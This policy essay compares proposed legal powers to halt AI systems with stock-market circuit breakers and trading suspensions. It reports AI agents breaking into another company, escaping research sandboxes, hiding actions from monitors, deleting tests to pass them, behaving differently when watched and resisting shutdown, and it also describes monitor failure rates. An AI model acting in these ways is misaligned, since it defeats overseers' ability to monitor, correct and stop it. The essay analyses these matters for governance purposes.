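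### H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a power specifically for AI. Lieu said it was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The clauses below follow the text Lieu posted, *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

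The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, but only if the company offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not cover one released this year, because it earned nothing last year. If it means such systems generally, the bill covers the large developers. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the point when updating the definitions. The bill less clearly covers a model that a developer uses only inside the company.

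*Trigger.* The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
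- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

This is more specific than the SEC's opinion about the public interest, and a court could check it against evidence. But the last kind is very broad. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. Nobody is hurt, but the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal, so the Secretary could issue an order.

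The trigger is also narrow in places where officials might want to act. Amazon's jailbreak probably would not have qualified, since it caused no deaths or damage and the model was doing what its user asked. The trigger also excludes incidents during structured tests, including "red-teaming", in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reported in August that the agents were taking part in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI could have claimed the exception, but the government could have argued, with good reason, that a test stops being structured once the agents break into somebody else's computers.

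The Secretary acts through CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their consent. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and can range from blocking one account to shutting the system down. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and milder steps such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. The SEC, by contrast, can only suspend trading in a stock or let it continue.

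The company carries out the order itself. It must keep the model's weights and operating records so that the stop can be reversed, and it must warn users where it can. Government inspectors then check that it has complied. The Secretary must report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

*Review.* If the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. The system stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal, so the company has a decision by noon the next Monday at the latest. This is much faster than the SEC's procedure, which kept Nano Magic waiting more than four years. The Secretary also cannot delay court review by failing to answer, because the company may challenge the original order in a federal appeals court in Washington within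 60 days. However, the bill sets no deadline for the court. It also gives customers no right to petition, so a company in Legion's position would need another legal basis for its case.

The bill sets no end date for an order, no renewal procedure and no test for lifting one. Lieu had signed a letter asking Commerce for its criteria and timeline, but the text of his bill, dated less than four weeks later, does not require either. Unless the Secretary writes an end date into an order, it lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court sets it aside.

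A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For the smallest company covered, 25 days at the maximum would equal a year's revenue from the technology. But another clause excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this clause would excuse a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency, as long as the developer repaired it within those 30 days.

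### Amendment NC12 in Britain

A British proposal focuses more on how a stopped system restarts. The MP Alex Sobel drafted it with the support of 11 other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independents. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let the government make regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it.

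The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised an important computer network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if there is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could act before the catastrophe happened, whether the AI had acted by itself or a human hacker had directed it. The American bill focuses on a system's unintended behaviour, so it covers many harmless incidents and could miss a dangerous attack that a person planned. Sobel's test avoids both problems, although a minister would have to judge the risk quickly and on incomplete evidence.

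Shutting down a whole data centre could also stop many services unrelated to the AI system. The amendment permits such a shutdown and, unlike H.R. 9917, does not expressly require a proportionate response.

Within seven days, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for a shutdown and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. Parliament would not have to vote, so the shutdown would continue even if most speakers opposed it.

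Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, much as American exchanges and brokers rehearse a market-wide halt. Before reopening, they would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. Neither the June order nor H.R. 9917 sets a condition for reopening in advance, as the amendment does. But the amendment doesn't specify who decides whether the measures are good enough, or how soon they must decide.

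The amendment's provision on appeals has a gap because it covers enforcement but not the original shutdown direction. If the minister suspects an operator of breaking the regulations and sends officials to switch systems off, the operator may go to the High Court, which can cancel the action and order compensation. An operator that obeyed the direction at once could still seek ordinary judicial review, but it might do worse than one that resisted. Still, compensation is a protection that both the American bill and the SEC's suspension power lack.

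The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. By late August the bill had reached the House of Lords, where Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed a change to find out whether its rules on digital services cover generative AI, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The power took effect in August 2026. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises legally binding. Anthropic and Commerce reached a similar agreement in June, but without a published procedure.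 Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction.

### The powers in one table

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | Duration | Renewal | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US order of June 2026** | Commerce's view of the risk to national security | Commerce Secretary | Two models, for all foreign nationals | Until further notice; 18 days in practice | Not needed | Not set in advance; a new safeguard and three commitments in practice |
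| **H.R. 9917** | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | One company's system, in whole or part | No limit | Not needed | Not specified |
| **UK amendment NC12** | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related compromise poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | A data centre or its AI systems | No limit | Not needed | Incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |
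| **EU AI Act, Article 93** | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | A general-purpose model on the EU market | No limit | Not needed | Not specified |
| **SEC ten-day suspension, for comparison** | SEC's opinion that the public interest and investor protection require it | SEC | One security | Up to 10 business days | Not on the same facts | Exchange stocks at once; over-the-counter quotes after a broker's review |

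The SEC's suspension is the only power in the table that ends if officials do nothing. Under the others, a company has to persuade an official or a judge to let it restart. The AI designs therefore have the advantage that a dangerous system would not come back merely because a date had passed. But an official will be blamed for restoring a system that then causes harm, and probably won't be blamed for leaving a harmless one off for another month. Presidents usually renew old emergencies for much the same reason.

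### Objections in Congress

In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a weaker measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. The bill isn't in the table because it gives no official the power to stop anything. Kennedy argued that humans must be able to shut down a system that becomes uncontrollable, perhaps because it has begun to improve itself.

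Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

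The revenue and computing thresholds in H.R. 9917 largely answer Paul's question, since a maker of prescription software would rarely meet them. But they do not protect the doctor if her software runs on a larger company's model and the government stops that model. In June businesses had to search their systems for tools that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised the firm's clients to do. Moving users to an earlier model would reduce the harm if that model does the job well enough and does not have the same fault.

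A House bill called the Frontier Act would go further than Lieu's by covering the development of AI as well as its use. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had also signed the June letter, introduced it in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four others. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials could act before an incident, which H.R. 9917 would not allow, but they would have to predict that one was coming.

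None of these bills was close to becoming law in mid-September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no movement on AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush it. The House had only a few days left before a break lasting until after the November elections. Trump had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", although his own Commerce Department had imposed the June order and kept the right to impose another.

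## Which parts of the financial design would work for an AI pause

Several researchers have borrowed the stock market's circuit breaker for AI, usually for agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or placing orders. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes confining agents to closed markets. A market would halt when its activity looked abnormal and restart once somebody had identified the kind of problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also draws on circuit breakers, and suggests a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the trade that follows, so that people have time to respond. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "Pause Button" for very large training runs, names financial regulation as one of its precedents.

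The threshold that triggers a halt is the best-known part of the financial design, but AI law covers less about how a stop ends. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when it could restart.

### Halting markets when AI traders fail

The financial design would apply most directly to AI used in finance. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This is an idea for research, not yet a proposed rule. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work, but Breeden thinks that could change quickly, and agents that all react to an event in the same way could worsen market stress.

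Nearly every part of the circuit breaker would still work for AI trading agents. The harm shows up in prices, exchanges already obey a common halt signal, and a firm could switch off a faulty agent within minutes and let people take over. Firms could use the halt to do this, whereas in 1997 most traders just waited out the half hour. But the existing American breaker would already halt trading after a 7 percent fall caused by AI, because it applies whatever the cause. A new guardrail would add something only if it acted earlier or stopped only AI orders, and exchanges could stop only AI orders if they knew which ones those were. If many firms relied on the same model, switching it off would also remove many of the buyers that the market needs when it reopens.

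Agents might learn to sell ahead of a halt, too. The Bank is experimenting with simulated markets, together with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which designs make AI agents herd. A simulation can run the same crash twice, once with a halt and once without, which is impossible in a real market. That would be a cleaner test of the magnet effect than any halt so far, although simulated agents may trade differently from the ones firms use.

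### An alarm in place of an index

Outside the markets, no public number drops when an AI system starts to go wrong, so somebody has to judge whether people have lost control of it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), a Brown University white paper, that the people responsible may not agree quickly enough. A trigger based on deaths or damage would be easier to check but would come too late for a disaster that unfolds in hours.

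OpenAI uses a partial substitute, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Software monitors its more capable models while they train or take tests with tools, and pages staff if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They don't have to decide that the system is dangerous before they pause. By OpenAI's account, people carry out the pause, although Fortune (2026) calls it automatic. Fully automatic shutdown is a later goal, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

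The rule works only as well as the monitoring that triggers it. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it designed that monitoring after studying the attack. Axios reports that Anthropic tried 40 simulated attacks on its own monitoring ten times each, and that the monitoring caught eight of them every time and never caught 20. A stock index can lag, as the S&P 500 did on 9 March 2020, but the lag isn't deliberate. Perez points out that a capable agent can corrupt the evidence people would use to decide whether to stop it.

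Tests for dangerous abilities come closer to providing a numerical trigger. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for AI developers, a company would pause certain work each time a model failed a set of such tests. Testing may get harder as models improve. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra, a model unusually good at hacking, recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A test that works this year could become outdated, as the NYSE's 250-point trigger did. That trigger came to halt trading too readily, but an outdated test would miss dangers.

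An alarm is better suited to triggering a short stop than a long one. If a false alarm loses only an afternoon's work, a developer can accept a sensitive trigger, and its staff can use the afternoon to check whether a longer stop is justified.

### Stopping one developer or all of them

An exchange that halts under the market-wide rule loses no business to its rivals, because they halt too, but an AI developer that stops alone does lose business. Rodriguez argues that each week a company holds back lets its rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build.

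A common signal would remove that penalty. *Coordinated Pausing* includes one, so other developers would hear about the dangerous model and pause related work too. But shares tend to fall together, while a fault in one company's model may be unrelated to anyone else's. Stopping every developer because one misconfigured a server would punish the careful ones and leave customers without a sound alternative. The SEC's practice of naming a single security is a better guide for faults like that.

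A general stop makes more sense if the danger comes from something the companies share. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed part of their trouble in 2026 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to cheat to get it. But each company could fix its own training without waiting for the other.

### Where the signal would have to reach

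In June, Anthropic could cut off its customers within hours because they used its models through services it controlled. Vermeer calls a local stop like this "technically trivial", but thinks a global one is almost impossible.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why a single switch can't deal with every incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block that person's access, but an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require different companies to make several broader cuts at the same time. Officials would first have to find out where the incident was coming from, what the least disruptive remedy was, who controlled it and how to check that it had worked, all of which is already known when a stock market is halted.

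Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses to an agent that has escaped control:

1. detect what it is doing;
2. disconnect it and revoke its passwords;
3. shut down the model;
4. shut down the data centre;
5. make network companies cut the connections;
6. cut the electricity.

Any of these can fail. The agent may hold passwords that nobody knows about, or copies may be running on computers that the developer doesn't control. Cutting grid power may not shut down a data centre, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their connection. The white paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. It considers only American law and a fairly favourable case, in which officials can identify the hardware and the agent can't quickly move elsewhere.

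Some developers also publish their models' weights, and an order to the developer cannot stop the copies that other people have downloaded. Breeden notes that such open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. Stopping a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months before a similar ability is available elsewhere, though that could still be worthwhile if they use the time to repair their software.

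New legal powers would help more with some harms than with others. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reports of harm by AI. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he analyzed, nobody stopped the system. In cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores, somebody could often have intervened but had no clear authority. The technical means to intervene were mostly missing for vehicles, robots and agents. These proportions are rough because they depend on the models' guesses about what might have been possible. If the pattern is right, though, an emergency power would help least with vehicles, robots and agents, which worry legislators most.

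A pause would be easier to enforce on training than on use. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers who want a long pause, says a model well beyond today's best would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. But Anthropic has warned, in a report quoted by the National University of Singapore, that training is "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both may be right, because a huge data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily see whether it is training a new model or serving an old one.

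Rehearsals like the stock market's yearly tests would be useful whichever switch the officials chose. In Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026), Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at Harvard, said he knew of no public evidence of an AI company holding anything like a fire drill.

### What a developer can repair in ten days

The pauses that developers imposed on themselves in 2026 give some idea of what they can do in ten business days, or two weeks. The table draws on OpenAI's August announcement, on Rodriguez for the length of the second pause, and on The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* for the third. The last row draws on Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took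 unauthorized actions*.

| Pause | What stopped | What it was waiting for | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Better-isolated computers and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run | More evidence that its models behave as intended | A few weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Repairs to research systems that agents could escape | 11 days |
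| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | For those still closed on 31 August, manual review or better monitoring | Several weeks for most |

The two pauses that would have fitted within the SEC's limit were mainly about security. Engineers can find a flaw in a network, fix it and test whether an agent still gets out. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune reported that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted on 1 October.

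Evidence about a model's behaviour does not arrive on a fixed timetable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), said that pacing AI is about having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay.

Even the security repairs were incomplete. OpenAI spent two weeks hardening its research systems in the summer, but in September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The companies also chose their own restart dates while competing with each other, so these figures measure how long they were willing to wait, which may be less time than a full repair would take.

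This seems to favour leaving the end open, as the AI bills do. But when an order expires, the developer only regains the choice of whether to restart, and it may wait. OpenAI waited 11 days in September with no order in force. Expiry is dangerous if the developer is careless or doesn't believe the problem is real, so officials would need a way to extend the stop in those cases.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre could need a message from the authorities each minute to keep running. Permission to operate would then expire by default, whereas in the financial system it is the halt that expires. The chips would stop even if officials were slow to act or an AI agent had blocked their order. But a broken cable could shut down a hospital's software, and whoever controlled the signal could stop any operator by withholding it.

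Some proposed pauses would last far longer than any emergency power should. An open letter in 2023 asked for six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the researchers from the Mint article want a pause of perhaps ten years, enforced by making only chips that can't practically train new models. A measure like that needs legislation and treaties. An emergency order could at most impose a temporary halt while legislators decide, as the SEC's short-selling ban did until the bank rescue became law.

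### The June order with a ten-day limit

A ten-business-day limit on Commerce's order of 12 June would hardly have shortened the Fable 5 outage. The letter reached Anthropic after 5 p.m. on a Friday. When the SEC suspended QMMM on a Friday, it counted from the following Monday. Counted that way, and leaving out the holiday on 19 June, the ten days would have run from Monday 15 June to Monday 29 June, two days before Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Counting the Friday itself would move the end to 26 June.

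A known end date would have changed the negotiations more. Anthropic could have refused any commitments that went beyond the fault in Fable 5. Commerce would have struggled to justify keeping the model off after 29 June, because three days earlier it had let approved organisations use Mythos 5, which had weaker safeguards. Customers would also have known on the first weekend whether to wait or rebuild their systems around another model.

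The limit also has drawbacks. Commerce restored access in stages, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard. Perez considers this a kind of structured reopening that AI laws almost entirely neglect. A company that only has to wait two weeks has less reason to accept such conditions. By luck, the limit would have fitted this repair almost exactly, because Anthropic finished its new classifier by 30 June. If the work had taken until August, the model could have come back with the fault still in it. The harm would probably have been small, since weaker models could apparently find the same software flaws, but a model with truly new abilities might do more harm.

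The time limit would not have narrowed the order or stopped Commerce from keeping its evidence secret. A customer's lawsuit would have become moot even sooner. A limit on orders also would not restrain informal pressure, such as requests, which have no expiry date. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month because the government asked it to.

### New facts are easy to find

Under the Supreme Court's *Sloan* ruling, the SEC can't suspend trading in a stock twice because of the same circumstances. The same rule would restrain officials less in an AI pause, because testing during a pause tends to turn up new facts. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws during the September pause. An agency that could renew an order on new facts might have used each flaw to justify another ten days.

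A stricter definition causes the opposite problem. Suppose officials stop a model because a certain request makes it write code for attacking hospitals. On the ninth day, a researcher finds a differently worded request with the same result. If this doesn't count as new, the model can return even though everyone knows the repair is inadequate. If it does count, the stop could last as long as researchers keep finding such requests.

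Officials could require evidence of a new ability, not just a new method of eliciting a known one, before issuing a new order. Another way to get the same attack code would not qualify, but evidence that the model can also help somebody make a biological weapon would. If the developer retrains the model, somebody would still have to decide whether the new version is the same system.

The SEC's emergency order is probably a better pattern. It can continue on the same facts, but only for up to 30 calendar days. In June, that limit would have let Commerce keep the models off until about 12 July. Thirty days would also have been ample for OpenAI's two security pauses. If the system still seemed dangerous after that, officials would have to show a judge their evidence and persuade the judge to extend the stop.

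### Sorting safe systems from unsafe ones

In 1933 federal examiners had regular reports on every national bank but still let many unsound banks reopen. People who evaluate AI have less information. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as it later found, and that such misbehaviour remains difficult to detect reliably. Rodriguez reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Rodriguez is arguing for outside limits on the companies, but Anthropic's admission supports her on how hard the testing is.

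A pause that has to last until somebody proves a model safe in general may never end, but a pause without any exit criteria is "merely a deferral", as NUS puts it. Officials can avoid both problems by tying the exit criteria to the reason for the pause. If they paused a model because of one way around its safeguards, evaluators can check whether that method still works. If an agent escaped from a test, engineers can check whether it can escape again. Such criteria show the developer what to repair, and meeting them resolves the reason for the pause, though it doesn't show that the system is safe.

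Reopening in stages would also work well for an AI pause. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models wherever they could run code or reach the internet from its research computers. It then reviewed each piece of work separately, let some resume under new controls, and gave safety research priority in moving to more secure systems. When training restarted in October, the models had no internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Stages limit the harm from a mistake because people can see how a system behaves before they give it more freedom, but they help less if the system behaves well only while somebody is watching.

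OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were ready. METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses at OpenAI in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A law could require an outside group to confirm the repairs before a restart. The law would also need to set a deadline for the group's answer, because otherwise an honest company could wait as long as Nano Magic did for a dealer.

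AI has no equivalent of the emergency currency of 1933. When officials licensed a weak bank by mistake, the Reserve Banks could lend it money until depositors calmed down. If evaluators approve a model that then helps someone shut down a power grid, nobody can supply the victims with electricity in the same way. Evaluators therefore need to sort safe models from unsafe ones more accurately than officials sorted banks in 1933, and at present they are probably less accurate.

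### What developers and their models might do before a stop

A developer that expects a pause may act early, like the investors in Chen's model who sell before a trading halt. If a law were going to pause training runs above a certain size, companies would have reason to finish theirs first. They would also have reason not to report an incident if the report could trigger a pause. Anthropic has said that when others pause, the "incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead.

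Nobody has measured how companies would report incidents if a report could trigger a shutdown, since no such threshold exists yet. Companies did volunteer a good deal of information in 2026. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which its models got into real computer systems. But no law made these reports a trigger for a shutdown, so they don't show what the companies would do if one did.

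The financial evidence is weak, but it suggests keeping the first stop mild. Chinese traders who feared being unable to sell until the next day had good reason to sell at once, while a 15-minute halt gives much less reason to hurry. Similarly, a company might report a fault if it expected a two-week pause, but hide it if it expected its product to be shut down indefinitely. Placing evaluators inside the companies, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in September, would make faults harder to hide.

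Unlike a share, an AI system may also anticipate a stop. Perez reviews mathematical work showing that agents which meet some modest-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, or to make them press it, even when they have to give something up to do so. Other work shows that a system trained by reinforcement learning can learn from repeated interruptions to avoid them or to seek them out. Some models have also resisted shutdown in controlled tests. This is a good reason to put the switch where the system can't reach it, though it doesn't prove that every system will resist. The same evidence also weakens the case for publishing the threshold. Traders can rehearse for a halt because they know what triggers it, but an AI system that knew its own trigger could learn to stay just below it.
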